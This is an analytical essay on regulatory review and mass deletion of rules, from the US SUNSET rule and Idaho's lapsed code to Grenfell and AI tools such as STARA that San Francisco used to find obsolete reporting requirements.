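On 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule called Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely, or SUNSET. HHS's *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022) explains how it would have worked:

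1. Officials would assess each regulation to see whether it had a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small bodies.
2. If it did, they would review it as Section 610 requires.
3. If the review found that the regulation needed changing or repealing, they would generally have two years to do so.
4. If they missed the deadline for the assessment or review, the regulation would expire.

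The deadline was ten years after the department had made or last reviewed the regulation, or five years after the year in which SUNSET took effect, whichever came latest. The health secretary could extend it once, by up to a year. A small set of regulations was exempt.

In *Sundown for the SUNSET Rule?*, a debate published by the Regulatory Transparency Project, Jonah Hecht, a former deputy general counsel at the department, defended the rule. Section 610 had required reviews every ten years since 1980, and several presidents had called for more, yet many of the department's significant regulations had not been reviewed. A 2019 survey using AI had found that 85% of its regulations from before 1990 had never been amended. People had been able to sue agencies that ignored Section 610 since the 1990s, but hardly anyone had. Hecht argued that officials would do the reviews only if failing to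 do them had a consequence. He added that many US states and European countries put expiry dates on regulations without large numbers of them lapsing.

Others partly agree with this diagnosis. The American Action Forum's *Lack of information hinders regulatory review* notes that agencies face no consequences for skipping reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* argues that agencies are unlikely to do many more Section 610 reviews without tracking, oversight and meaningful enforcement. But incentives are only part of the problem. *The Role of Public Participation in Retrospective Review of Regulations* (Pérez and Prasad, 2020) also lists limited resources and the difficulty of the analysis, neither of which a deadline would fix.

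William Funk, a law professor who opposed the rule in the same debate, agreed that the department had not done all the required reviews. He thought this was because it had more important work to do. He argued that a deadline would give officials an incentive to mark a regulation as reviewed without giving it much thought. The review that rested on an absence of public comments suggests this can happen even when no regulation is about to expire.

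Much of the dispute was about how long an assessment would take. The department had originally assumed between 3 and 10 hours. Under the Biden administration it raised the estimate to between 40 and 100, because officials would have to announce each assessment, collect data, consult experts, consider comments and publish the full analysis. Nobody ever timed an assessment, and each administration's estimate suited its policy. In a mass deletion, checking 100,000 flagged rules in a year would take between 2,000 and 5,000 people at 40 to 100 hours each, instead of the fifty needed at one hour each.

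Santa Clara County in California and several other plaintiffs sued in March 2021. The department postponed the rule and then withdrew it in May 2022. Almost all of the more than 500 comments on the original proposal had opposed it, including those from large industry associations. HHS concluded that uncertainty about which regulations would survive could disrupt businesses' planning, contracts and product development.

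The department gave other reasons for the withdrawal. Reviews on this scale would take staff away from other health work, and if officials did not finish them, regulations that people depended on would lapse. Some commenters feared that poor, elderly or disabled people could lose services if the regulations on eligibility expired. In the original rule, the department had played down this danger by assuming that officials would meet every deadline. The department also decided, citing *Regents* and other cases, that automatic expiry was unlawful because an agency must consider the factual basis for a regulation before eliminating it. It did not object to giving an individual regulation an expiry date if the public had first been able to comment on that date.

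SUNSET's test had little to do with whether a regulation still served a purpose. An office could let a vital food-safety regulation lapse because it was too overworked to meet a deadline, or keep an obsolete one by signing off on it in time. An agency can instead schedule a review without the threat of expiry. In 2013 the National Marine Fisheries Service removed the expiry date from a rule limiting the speed of ships that might hit North Atlantic right whales, and promised to review the rule's costs and benefits within five years. This protects the rule if the agency is late, but removes the penalty that Hecht thought necessary.

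In 2017, President Trump told agencies to repeal two regulations for every new one. The Cato Institute found that agencies repealed few old rules as a result, because they issued so few new ones. The White House finished reviewing 46 final rules in the last nine months of 2017, compared with 205 in the same months of 2009.

### How the Law Commissions retire a statute

In the United Kingdom, lawyers who do not administer the statutes have done much of the work of finding obsolete ones. The Law Commissions Act 1965 created one commission for England and Wales and another for Scotland, and made the repeal of obsolete and unnecessary laws part of their job.

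For each candidate, the commissions' staff try to establish why Parliament passed the law, what became of the problem it addressed and whether later legislation has replaced it. They use the statute book, parliamentary papers and archives, and may need local records if an Act concerned a single bridge or workhouse. They then publish a consultation paper explaining the law's history and why it seems to have no further use, and send it to those who might know otherwise, such as government departments, local councils and the successors of organisations named in the Act. If somebody shows that a provision still does something, the commissions can drop the proposal or draft a clause that preserves the useful part.

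This is close to what Chesterton asked for, but the reformer also consults the people a repeal might affect. The process is slow. Between 1965 and 2013 Parliament passed 19 of the resulting bills, which repealed more than 3,000 whole Acts, or roughly 60 a year. The Statute Law (Repeals) Act 2013 alone repealed about 800, including many for railway companies in British India.

In June 2015 the commissions published another draft bill, which would have repealed parts of the Statute of Marlborough of 1267, among other laws. No government found parliamentary time for it in the following years. AI might have shortened the research, but the bill stalled after the research was finished.

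The commissions' files could help answer the question that the American records leave open. Every proposal they dropped after consultation concerned a law that a lawyer had thought obsolete after studying its history. Counting those laws would give a rough minimum for the number of laws still in use that the same lawyers would have struck without consultation. The count would miss any law whose beneficiaries never saw the consultation paper.

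## What happened when governments removed rules in bulk

The Law Commissions retired about 60 Acts a year. Several governments have tried to remove rules much faster, and the four programmes below did so without AI. Each is a rough natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers can study even though it wasn't made for research. Most of the governments recorded how many rules they removed and little else.

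| Programme | How officials chose the rules | What happened if nobody acted | Reported removals | Evidence of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1998 | Ministries had to find half of all regulations to remove | The rule stayed, but the target remained | 5,430 of 11,125 regulations in under a year | An economic recovery with several other causes |
| British Columbia, 2001–2004 | Ministries chose, aiming for a cut of one-third | The rule stayed, but the target remained | 382,139 requirements fell to 237,604 in three years | Faster growth, but taxes fell at the same time |
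| Idaho, 2019 | Agencies looked for duplicated, outdated or unenforceable rules | The rule expired | More than 30,000 of at least 72,000 restrictions in a year | Counts only |
| United Kingdom, 2022–2023 | Departments listed laws they no longer needed | At first the law would have expired; after a change of plan it stayed | Parliament listed 587 laws for expiry | Counts only |

### Quotas in South Korea and British Columbia

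South Korea was in a financial crisis when President Kim Dae-jung took office in February 1998. The government's reform plan called for ministries to eliminate at least half of all regulations by the end of that year, according to *Administrative and regulatory reform of Korea in a time of national crisis*. They abolished 49% and amended another 22%.

A quota sets the number of rules a ministry must remove, without any evidence of how many are obsolete. If 30 of a ministry's 100 rules are obsolete, a 50% quota makes it delete at least 20 that still have an effect. If 70 are obsolete, the ministry can meet the quota and leave 20 of them in place. Some of the rules that still have an effect may do more harm than good, but the quota doesn't identify those either.

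Korea's economy recovered strongly in 1999 and 2000. The OECD (2000), an organisation of mostly rich countries, credited an ambitious programme of regulatory, financial and structural reforms. But Korea had also received a large international rescue loan, and a weaker currency was helping its exporters, so we can't tell from the recovery how much the deletions contributed. By 2013 the official register held about 15,000 regulations, more than before the cut, partly because ministries had changed how they counted them. In April 2026 the government overhauled the whole system for the first time in 28 years. Financial News (2026) reported that the government wanted to rely less on cleaning up regulations after they had been made.

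British Columbia set a smaller target and kept better records. The Liberal Party won the Canadian province's 2001 election after promising to cut the regulatory burden by one-third in three years. The new government counted requirements instead of regulations, because nine workplace safety regulations alone contained 35,308 requirements. A requirement was any step a person had to take, or any information they had to provide, to get a service or do business. Each ministry counted its own requirements, chose which to remove, and had to eliminate two for every one it added.

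*Cutting Red Tape in Canada* (Jones 2015) describes the programme from a supporter's point of view, since Jones was an executive of a small-business group that campaigns against red tape. Rules had governed the size of televisions in restaurants, the number of par-four holes on golf courses, and the size of the nails forestry companies used in bridges over streams. The nail rule is less obviously pointless than the other two, because a bridge can fail if its fastenings are too weak. A reviewer could reasonably replace it with a rule about how much weight the bridge must bear, but would first have to consider how the nails affect the bridge's strength.

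The count, like RegData, treated every requirement alike, so writing a name on a form counted the same as holding a safety committee meeting. The TaxPayers' Alliance's *Worthless government pledges to cut red tape*, which praises the programme, notes that a department could halve a form's requirements by halving its lines. By March 2004 the forests ministry had cut its count by half and the health services ministry by only 5%. The workers' compensation board had removed 10,606 requirements, but that number alone does not show whether workers lost any protection.

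Officials first put the starting total at 382,139 requirements, then lowered it to 360,295 after finding that they had counted some twice. A later study of economic growth gives a starting total of 330,812. The total also fell by about 31,000 between the end of March and June 2004, when the three years ended. That was three times the average pace until then, which suggests either a late rush or another recount.

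The Government of British Columbia kept reporting progress by this measure, and its *Red tape reduction* puts the reduction since 2001 at 157,000 requirements, or 47%. A Times Colonist columnist questioned one of its examples, the merging of government websites, which might save people a click or two without removing any obligation.

### Did British Columbia's cuts make it richer?

British Columbia's economy lagged behind the rest of Canada in the 1990s and overtook it after 2001. In *Regulation and Economic Growth*, Coffey and McLaughlin (2021) tried to measure how much of the change was due to the province's cuts to regulation. They are two of the three economists who estimated that federal regulation had cost the United States $4 trillion.

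They first compared 135 industries in British Columbia with the same industries in the other nine provinces. Average annual growth in output per person rose from 0.6% to 1.4% in British Columbia and fell from 4.3% to 0.7% elsewhere. If growth in British Columbia would otherwise have fallen as much as it did elsewhere, the reforms added 4.4 percentage points a year. But the slowdown elsewhere accounts for 3.6 of those points, so the result depends mainly on that assumption.

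For a better comparison, the researchers built a synthetic control for each industry. This is a weighted average of the same industry in other provinces, chosen because it had followed a similar path before 2001. The estimated effect shrank to 1.4 points, less than a third of the original figure.

A synthetic control cannot separate the effects of the regulatory cuts from those of the government's other policies. In 2001 the government also lowered personal income tax rates by 25%, stopped charging sales tax on production machinery, and abolished a tax on the capital of non-financial companies. Coffey and McLaughlin acknowledge that their comparisons between provinces cannot rule out these tax changes as the explanation.

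Their third method compares industries. They reasoned that tax cuts would affect every industry equally, so if growth improved most where regulation fell most, deregulation was probably responsible. Using counts of restrictive words in the regulations of British Columbia and Ontario, they estimated that a 36% cut would add about one percentage point to annual growth. This result is weakened by the possibility that the tax cuts did not affect every industry equally, since a tax cut on machinery helps a sawmill more than an accountancy firm. It is also weakened by missing data, because the researchers could not find British Columbia's regulations for 1998 to 2002, a period that includes the start of the programme.

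The study makes it plausible that the cuts helped but doesn't establish how much. Like the $4 trillion estimate, it measures only output, not whatever the rules protected.

The Northern Miner's *Gov't commissioned review condemns BC's 'professional reliance' model* reports that the government elected in 2001 also planned to shrink the public service. For decisions about forests, mines and other natural resources, it came to rely on engineers, foresters and biologists hired by the companies themselves. Evidence about protection came much later, in 2018, when a review led by the environmental lawyer Mark Haddock criticised this system and made 121 recommendations. Government of British Columbia's *Professional Reliance in the Natural Resources* (2019) explains that the province responded to the first two with a law on the governance of these professions.

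Business groups disputed the diagnosis. In *Professional Reliance Review Report Provides Solutions Looking for a Problem* (2018), the Business Council of British Columbia objected that the recommendations went well beyond an assessment of how professionals had performed. Haddock's review is evidence of weak oversight, but it does not measure how much damage followed from the 2001 cuts. Still, anyone judging the programme in 2004 would have had the full count of removals, while the review came 14 years later.

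### Expiry by default in Idaho

Idaho's regulations expire every year unless the state legislature renews them. The legislature had always renewed them at the end of the session, in what members called the "going-home" bill. In April 2019 legislators quarrelled over how the state should make rules and went home without passing the bill, so the entire code was due to expire on 1 July. It contained 736 chapters and at least 72,000 restrictions (Office of the Governor of Idaho, *Governor Little outlines process to keep administrative rules in effect*, 2019).

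Idaho Governor Brad Little told agencies to reissue the rules they needed as temporary ones and let the rest expire. Ballotpedia's *Governor Brad Little says Idaho is the least regulated state* (2019) reports that agencies were to remove duplication without changing fundamental policies. Alex Adams, the official in charge, told The Federalist (2019), a conservative magazine, that the rules targeted for removal were "clearly obsolete, outdated, or unenforceable".

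Idaho agencies took only four weeks to choose a third of their chapters of rules for cutting or simplifying, according to Idaho Education News' *Little plans to cut or simplify one third of administrative rules*. In May the Idaho Division of Financial Management (2019) published a plan that assigned every chapter to one of four lists: keep, let expire, let expire in part, or rewrite. The public had three weeks to comment, so anyone whom a rule protected without their knowledge would have had to find out in that time. *Idaho administrative rules republished* (Office of the Governor of Idaho, 2019) reports that agencies held more than 40 public meetings and that nearly all the comments asked for further cuts.

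Idaho's rules expired by default under the law, but in practice an official looked at each chapter and decided where it belonged. Officials could do this because Idaho had a complete code in one place. Agencies could not lose a chapter by forgetting it existed, though they could still misjudge what it did.

In December Little announced that the state had cut or simplified 75% of its rules. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the state had removed more than 30,000 restrictions and some 1,800 pages. These cuts amounted to about 40% of the restrictions but only 22% of the pages, so the code lost a larger share of words such as "must" and "shall" than of its text overall. Rewriting rules can produce this result without relieving anyone of a duty.

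*Idaho cuts and simplifies 75 percent of rules in one year*, an announcement from the Office of the Governor of Idaho, quotes a White House aide who credited regulatory reform under President Trump and Governor Little with some of the lowest poverty numbers on record. The latest official poverty figures at the time were for 2018, before Little took office, so they cannot be evidence of what Idaho's cuts achieved.

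The following January, Little ordered agencies to review a fifth of their rules each year, according to Ballotpedia's *Idaho legislature repeals entire regulatory code*. The agencies therefore had five years to review a code they had sorted in a few weeks in 2019.

### Why the United Kingdom gave up on expiry

When the United Kingdom left the European Union, Parliament kept thousands of EU-derived laws in force so that the rules would not change overnight. A bill introduced in September 2022 would have made most of them expire at the end of 2023. *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023* (Cowie, 2023), a briefing for members of Parliament, explains that each of these laws would have lapsed unless a minister exempted it, rewrote it or postponed its expiry until June 2026. The bill exempted Acts of Parliament and several hundred financial rules.

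Ministers argued that a deadline would make departments review their laws, as did supporters of the American SUNSET rule. But unlike Idaho, the government lacked a complete list of the laws that would expire.

The UK government's *Retained EU law and assimilated law dashboard* (2022) listed 2,417 laws when it first appeared, three months before the government introduced a bill that would let such laws expire. A single update in 2023 added 1,080, and by July of that year the total had passed 4,900, more than double the number catalogued when MPs first voted on the bill in October 2022. The final count, in July 2026, was 6,921. The bill exempted some of the later additions, but Sir Jonathan Jones, formerly the government's chief legal official, warned that a law could expire by accident because nobody had noticed it.

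On 10 May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, abandoned automatic expiry. Her written statement to Parliament, which Cowie quotes, cited the growing number of laws and the risk of legal uncertainty. She said that departments were increasingly keeping EU laws to avoid legal trouble, and that reform was coming second. The deadline had made departments work, but much of that work went into saving laws. This was sensible under automatic expiry, because a department would lose little by saving a useless law but might leave a gap in the statute book by overlooking an important one.

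The final Act reversed the default by keeping every law except the 587 it listed to expire at the end of 2023. Ministers had until 31 October to spare any law listed by mistake.

Mondaq's *The Dekagram* (2023), a summary by lawyers, reports that four of the laws listed for revocation turned out to be necessary. The UK government's draft *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 (Revocation and Sunset Disapplication)* (2023) identifies them. One sets a common method for investigating accidents at sea, another concerns the disclosure of vehicle-testing information, and two allow the sale of certain products containing copper for essential uses. The draft also kept three laws on promoting farm products, but only for Northern Ireland. Officials had meanwhile found 93 more obsolete laws to revoke.

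Four out of 587 is about 0.7%. This is one of the few real figures for how often people mistake a law still in use for an obsolete one, but the rate in other programmes is probably higher. Departments had chosen these laws from a stock of thousands as the safest to remove, and the figure includes only mistakes noticed within a few months.

A law's title could make it seem more or less worth keeping than it was. For example, the 93 additional laws included a 1987 decision about exchanging information in a radiological emergency. It was an arrangement among members of Euratom, the European nuclear organisation that the United Kingdom left in 2020, so the country had less reason to keep it than the title suggests.

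The UK government (2026) reports that it had revoked or reformed 2,572 of these laws by December 2025. This total combines revoked laws with amended ones, and it does not show how the changes affected businesses or the public. The government stopped keeping count in June 2026, when its legal duty to do so ended.

### Airlines and trucking

The best evidence that removing rules can bring large benefits comes from American transport. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. It had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938. The Airline Deregulation Act removed these controls in stages, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 did much the same for road freight, where hauliers had needed federal licences for particular routes and goods.

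Before Congress deregulated airlines and trucking, it had unusually good evidence of what the rules did. The Civil Aeronautics Board had no power over flights within a single state, so economists could compare regulated and unregulated fares. Airlines flying only within California or Texas charged roughly half as much as interstate airlines did for similar distances. In trucking, court rulings in the 1950s freed fresh and frozen poultry from federal control, and the cost of carrying it fell by about a third.

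*The Evolution of the Airline Industry* (1995), by the economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston, estimated that fares in 1993 were 22% lower than they would have been under regulation. Because fuel prices, wages and aircraft had all changed since 1978, Morrison and Winston did not simply compare fares in the two years. They estimated what fares would have been under the old system at later costs. This estimate assumes that regulators would have gone on setting fares in the same way. The earlier comparisons within California and Texas do not need that assumption and also indicate that deregulation lowered fares, so the evidence for that claim is strong.

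Trucking deregulation left some people worse off. Nancy Rose (1987) found that unionised truck drivers earned about 50% more than non-union drivers in the mid-1970s, but less than 30% more after deregulation. Trucking licences, which companies had bought and sold for large sums, became almost worthless. These losses are also evidence that the rules had largely benefited licence-holders and their employees, at customers' expense.

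The old airline rules also served to keep unprofitable flights to small towns going. Congress knew this and created a subsidy, the Essential Air Service, to pay for those flights. It also left the FAA's safety rules in place, and the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. Congress removed one system of economic controls after years of study and hearings, and replaced the part it wanted to keep. The airline reform is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a government deletes thousands of unrelated rules without knowing what they are for.

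### Fire safety before Grenfell

When a government removes controls on fares, fares can change within months. Harm from weaker protection against rare disasters takes longer to appear. If a deleted rule had been preventing one disaster every twenty years on average, an evaluation three years after the deletion would have an 86% chance of finding that none had happened.

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through new cladding made of aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. A public inquiry published its final report in September 2024.

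In 2011 the British government adopted a rule called "one in, one out", under which a department that imposed a new cost on business had to remove an equal one. The government raised the required saving to twice the new cost in 2013 and to three times in 2016. A fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, had killed six people in 2009, and in 2013 the coroner urged the department responsible for housing to review its guidance on fire spreading over outside walls. The department had not published a revised version when Grenfell Tower burned in 2017.

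The inquiry concluded that the deregulatory agenda so dominated the department's thinking that "even matters affecting the safety of life were ignored, delayed or disregarded". Eric Pickles, the minister in charge from 2010 to 2015, told the inquiry that the campaign against red tape had not applied to building regulations. The inquiry rejected this because officials' evidence and documents from the time contradicted it.

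The main failure that the Grenfell inquiry traced to this policy was that the department kept a fire rule that did not work, although the fire is sometimes described as the result of deleting one. The department's guidance accepted panels that met a British standard called Class 0, which tested how flames spread across a product's surface, so panels with a dangerous plastic core could pass. In a government-funded test in 2001, panels of this kind burned violently, but the department neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. Replacing the standard would probably have meant stricter and more expensive requirements, which a department under orders to reduce costs had a reason to put off. In the terms used for errors of review, this was a wrongful retention that a policy of removing rules helped to prolong.

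The evidence supports the finding that deregulation delayed a necessary correction, but it is less certain that a prompt correction would have kept the cladding off the tower. The inquiry could read internal emails and question witnesses under oath, so it had better evidence of how the policy affected officials than any statistical study of regulation. However, it could not observe what would have happened without the policy, and the department had already failed to act on the 2001 test for almost a decade before "one in, one out" existed. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had misled customers about how their products behaved in fires, and it criticised the architects and contractors who worked on the tower.

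### Rules suspended during the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, governments suspended many rules at short notice because of Covid-19. Officials intended most of these waivers to be temporary, so the waivers show what happens when a government removes a rule and then has to decide whether to restore it.

The effects of the waivers are hard to isolate because patients were avoiding clinics, hospitals were short of staff, and almost everything else about medical care changed in the same weeks. Officials also chose to waive rules that were obstructing the emergency response, and they generally knew what those rules were for. The results are therefore more informative about rules with a known purpose than about those with a hidden one.

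Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, used to pay for most video appointments only if the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to a clinic to make the call. One reason for such limits was the fear that making appointments easier would increase their number and raise spending. The government lifted the restrictions in March 2020. Congress later made the change permanent for mental health care at home, but has extended most of the other changes only for limited periods. These temporary changes lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, until Congress restored them.

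*The Impact Of Telemedicine On Medicare Utilization, Spending, And Quality* (Nakamoto, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) compared patients of health systems that used video and telephone appointments heavily with patients of systems that used them little. In 2021 and 2022, patients of the heavy-use systems had about 2% more outpatient visits and slightly fewer emergency visits, and their care cost $248 (1.6%) more per person per year. The restriction on telemedicine had apparently saved money, as its makers intended, but only a little. The health systems were not a random sample, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

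Most states also let doctors treat patients by video without a licence from the patient's own state. Many of these waivers ended with the emergency, although some states replaced them with a simpler form of registration. A study of Medicare records for the first half of 2021 found that about 5% of telemedicine patients had an appointment with a clinician in another state. Many of these patients lived near a state border, and most of the appointments were with a clinician the patient had already met in person. This shows that the licensing rule had been getting in the way of ordinary care. The researchers did not measure how well the treatment went, so the study does not show whether the rule also protected patients from bad doctors.

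A waiver of methadone rules produced better evidence about harm. Methadone treats opioid addiction but can itself cause a fatal overdose, and most patients had to take it under supervision at a clinic almost every day. In March 2020 the federal government allowed stable patients to take home up to 28 days' supply. The obvious danger was more overdose deaths, which could be tracked because death certificates record the drugs involved. Researchers at two federal health agencies reported in 2022 that deaths involving methadone had jumped in March 2020, as had other overdose deaths, but then showed no upward trend. Methadone's share of all overdose deaths fell from 4.5% in 2019 to 3.2% in 2021, but this is weak evidence by itself because fentanyl was killing many more people in those years. The lack of an upward trend is more reassuring. The government made the looser rules permanent in 2024.

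Federal rules require nursing aides to complete at least 75 hours of training, and in 2020 the government let nursing homes employ aides for longer before they completed it. By 2022 inspectors were finding residents with pressure sores, weight loss and depression, and the government restored the requirement that June. It could not prove that untrained aides were responsible, because the homes were also short of staff. But officials could end the waiver without that proof because it was temporary and inspectors were visiting the homes.

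## AI tools that search legal codes for obsolete rules

Officials in Idaho and British Columbia went through their rules by hand, and the British government was still finding EU-derived laws more than two years after the date it had planned for them to expire. Software can list rules much faster, but that doesn't mean it can tell which ones still serve a purpose. Public accounts of AI-assisted reform often treat these two abilities as one.

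### Broken citations and old lottery games

The consulting firm Deloitte developed a tool called RegExplorer before modern language models existed. It searches for keywords, groups similar sections and maps the citations between them. In 2019 the US health department (HHS) used it on its own regulations and found about 300 broken citations, which point to provisions no longer at the cited location.

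HHS published a set of corrections the following year and credited AI with finding them. Ho and colleagues note that the corrections mostly updated citations and references, and suspect that RegExplorer's citation mapping contributed more than any AI. HHS described the exercise as a first step towards broader reform, but Ho and colleagues found no later mention of it in federal regulations.

Finding broken citations is a suitable task for software because a citation either leads to the right provision or doesn't. An official can correct a broken citation without knowing what the rule is for, and nobody loses any protection as a result.

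Ohio used the same tool to cut 2.2 million words and almost 900 rules from its administrative code, according to Jon Husted, then the lieutenant governor. In 2021 the state had projected that changes identified with AI would save $44 million and 58,000 hours of work over ten years.

By Ohio's most recent count, the number of rules had reached 930. Of these, 517 governed instant lottery games that the state no longer ran, some of which had ended more than a decade earlier. Another 179 were horse-racing rules that duplicated others. These two groups made up three-quarters of the total. Most of the words came from copies of university policies and of building and fire codes that are also published elsewhere.

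These were sensible deletions, but officials probably didn't need AI to find them. The Lottery Commission helped identify 243 of the game rules, and it presumably knew which games it had stopped selling. One of the more useful changes let the tax department contact people electronically instead of sending 600,000 pieces of certified mail a year, and Ohio expected this to save $3.4 million annually. According to Ho and colleagues, the agencies seem to have found the most meaningful changes of this kind themselves.

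Ho and colleagues built a competing tool, so they have a reason to judge RegExplorer harshly. But their breakdown of the deleted rules comes from Ohio's own annual reports and doesn't depend on their opinion of the software. The reports cannot show whether officials would eventually have dealt with the lottery rules without a project that made somebody look.

### Virginia's three years of manual review

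In 2022 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, created an Office of Regulatory Management and told it to reduce the state's regulatory requirements by 25%. Coordinators at 66 agencies spent the next three years reviewing the regulations provision by provision. By the office's own account, agencies streamlined about 35% of regulations, cut the text of guidance documents by more than 49%, and saved an estimated $1.4 billion a year.

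Virginia, which supporters have promoted as a model of AI-assisted reform, began its AI pilot only in 2025, when the manual review had roughly met the 25% target. Even if the AI was responsible for every later cut, it would account for only about ten of the 35 percentage points.

The pilot used software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded in April 2025 that won the contract about a month later. One of its founders spoke of helping elected officials to "circumvent" delays, consultants, lawyers and unelected bureaucrats. In Virginia, however, agency staff checked the software's output and added what it had missed. Vulcan has not published its method for classifying provisions, and no independent auditor has examined it, so outsiders can't tell how often the agencies had to correct it.

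The savings estimate may also be too high. One critic told the public broadcaster WHRO that a quarter or more of the deleted pages might be material that nobody read or cared about, in which case removing them would bring little economic benefit. This objection also applies to Ohio's lottery rules. If nobody has occasion to follow a rule, deleting it is safe but saves almost nothing.

### How STARA reads a legal code

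San Francisco has a much fuller record of what an AI search contributed and what people did with the results. Its municipal codes and the resolutions of its Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, run to about 16 million words. City lawyers could search them only by keyword, which works badly when drafters have described the same thing in different ways. In a well-known 1985 experiment, keyword searches of a large collection of legal documents found only 20% of the relevant ones.

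Researchers at Stanford's RegLab, which studies the use of AI in government, built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to find every provision of a given kind. Commercial research tools usually look for the few passages that best answer a lawyer's question, and so may leave out the rest. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge*, describe three stages:

1. STARA divides the code into separate provisions. To each one it attaches the legal context a reader would need, taken from headings, definitions, cross-references and editors' notes.
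2. A language model reads each provision with its context, decides whether it fits the description the user has given, and extracts details in a standard form.
3. The system organises the results and reports on them.

The first stage matters because a provision is often hard to understand by itself. Suppose a section reads, "The Director shall transmit these findings to the Board each year." This sentence creates a reporting requirement without using the words "report" or "department." A definition elsewhere in the chapter identifies the director, and the previous section describes the findings. A lawyer would look up both passages, and STARA gives them to the model in advance.

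STARA does not have to work out why a provision exists at any of these stages. The attached context explains the text, often well enough to show what the provision requires. To learn its purpose, a reviewer might need a committee report, an old newspaper or a conversation with the person who asked for the provision.

### The search for the city's commissions

San Francisco first tried STARA as a way to count its commissions and advisory bodies. In November 2024 the city's voters considered two rival proposals to reduce their number, although nobody knew how many there were. The City Attorney's Office had compiled a list by hand but suspected it was incomplete.

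The researchers and city lawyers wrote and revised a legal definition of a commission, then ran the search. STARA found all 113 bodies on the lawyers' list and more than 30 others that met the definition. City lawyers checked each result. Surani and colleagues give slightly different figures, 111 and 33.

This was a good test because the lawyers already knew many of the right answers. A tool that missed 3% of such bodies would have had about a one in thirty chance of finding all 113. The test is weaker evidence about bodies that are hard to recognise, since the lawyers' own searches may have missed the same ones. The team had also refined its definition on the same code it was searching, so a first attempt in another city might do worse.

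The list helped the task force that voters created to streamline the commissions, because it showed which bodies there were to choose from. Local News Matters' *San Francisco task force recommends cutting over 40% of city's boards* (2026) reports that the task force, which made the choices itself, recommended eliminating or merging more than 40% of 152 bodies.

### Asking departments about 488 reports

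To decide what else to look for, the team ran trial searches for fees, mandatory clauses in city contracts, and minimum staffing requirements, checking how many provisions there were and how hard they would be to change. It chose provisions that require city departments to write reports.

Reporting requirements are a relatively safe place to start. They can often be deleted without affecting other provisions, whereas a permit requirement is usually part of a larger scheme, and removing it may mean rewriting dozens of other provisions. A mistakenly deleted reporting requirement is also fairly easy to restore, so San Francisco's results are weak evidence about how the same approach would work for fire rules.

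STARA found 528 required reports. About 40 were already subject to other changes or could not be changed by an ordinary ordinance, for instance because they were in the city's charter or voters had approved them. For each of the remaining 488, city lawyers asked the department responsible whether it still produced the report, whether the reason for it remained valid, and what might go wrong without it.

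The answers often came from people's memories, because nobody had written the information into the code. Departments learned that they owed reports they had never known about. They also pointed out reports that looked obsolete but still served important oversight functions. A reviewer with only the text would probably have removed these reports. A count of such cases would show how often a plausible first impression is wrong.

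In June 2025 San Francisco proposed to delete 140 reporting requirements and modify 34, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). It left the other 64% unchanged. Some of those covered spending or bond money, some were recent, and others served a continuing policy or already had an end date.

Some of the deletions left little room for doubt. The public works director had to report every two years on the zones for newspaper racks, but the city had removed the last racks by 2025. Another provision required a report on naming an airport terminal after Harvey Milk, the city supervisor murdered in 1978, by a deadline that passed in 2018. In both cases, the evidence that the rule was obsolete was outside the code, on the streets or in the terminal.

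Other cases required more judgment. The Planning Department said it was failing to produce about half of its recurring reports and knew of no complaints. It also admitted that its April 2023 housing report had overstated evictions by 1,600 homes, or roughly 40%, without anyone noticing. The department took this as a sign that few people read its reports. That seems likely, but readers who trusted the figure and had no count of their own would also have missed the mistake.

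A report can be useful even if few people read it. The larger American water suppliers that had to send customers a summary of their violations may have committed fewer violations partly because managers knew they would have to write the summary. Ho and colleagues argue that unread reports produce no oversight. That is probably true of most of San Francisco's reports, but a lack of readers doesn't show that all of them are useless.

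The consultation had a built-in bias because the departments that chose which reports to propose for deletion were the ones that had to write them. City lawyers told Ho and colleagues that departments were universally enthusiastic about the project, which offered them less paperwork. Departments know how much work a report takes and often what it is for, but they have less reason to know how another office, a journalist or a tenants' group uses it.

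Some proposals got a wider hearing. For example, the Planning Commission publicly discussed the changes to planning reports. But for most reports, the people who used them had to wait to be heard until the ordinance reached the Board of Supervisors.

### The vote on 362 pages

The team went from the idea to a draft ordinance in about two months, and the city took another 13 months to pass it. The final version was 362 pages long and amended 11 of the city's codes.

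Angela Calvillo, the clerk of the board, seldom comments on legislation, but at a committee meeting on 18 June 2026 she called the ordinance "a deviation from the norm". The local news site Mission Local reported that the ordinance's official summary did not mention every change, and that she and a member of her staff had trouble working out what some passages did. Calvillo said that in future she would send such bills back to the City Attorney to be split into "bite-sized ordinances", according to San Francisco Public Press' *City Hall Debate*.

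Supervisor Myrna Melgar said she had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to understand the text. She thought the vast majority of the changes were sound but asked whether the city still needed to track whether women were paid the same as men. Rafael Mandelman, the board's president and the ordinance's sponsor, postponed the vote from 30 June to 14 July.

In those two weeks the supervisors put several reports back. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the text they restored or added:

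- The human resources director must report twice a year on sexual harassment complaints to the city's commission and department on the status of women.
- The women's department must report every two years on how women are represented on city property.
- The Office of Small Business must report how many small businesses win city contracts and what the contracts are worth.

Mission Local adds that the police and the district attorney must go on sharing domestic violence data with the women's department.

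One office writes most of these reports and a different one uses them. A consultation that began with the writers could easily have undervalued the reports, and the users' interest counted only after a public argument. The restorations don't prove that the original proposals were mistakes, because supervisors may also restore a report to satisfy a constituency. But after the departments had proposed to drop or reduce the reports, at least some people with a vote thought they still served a purpose.

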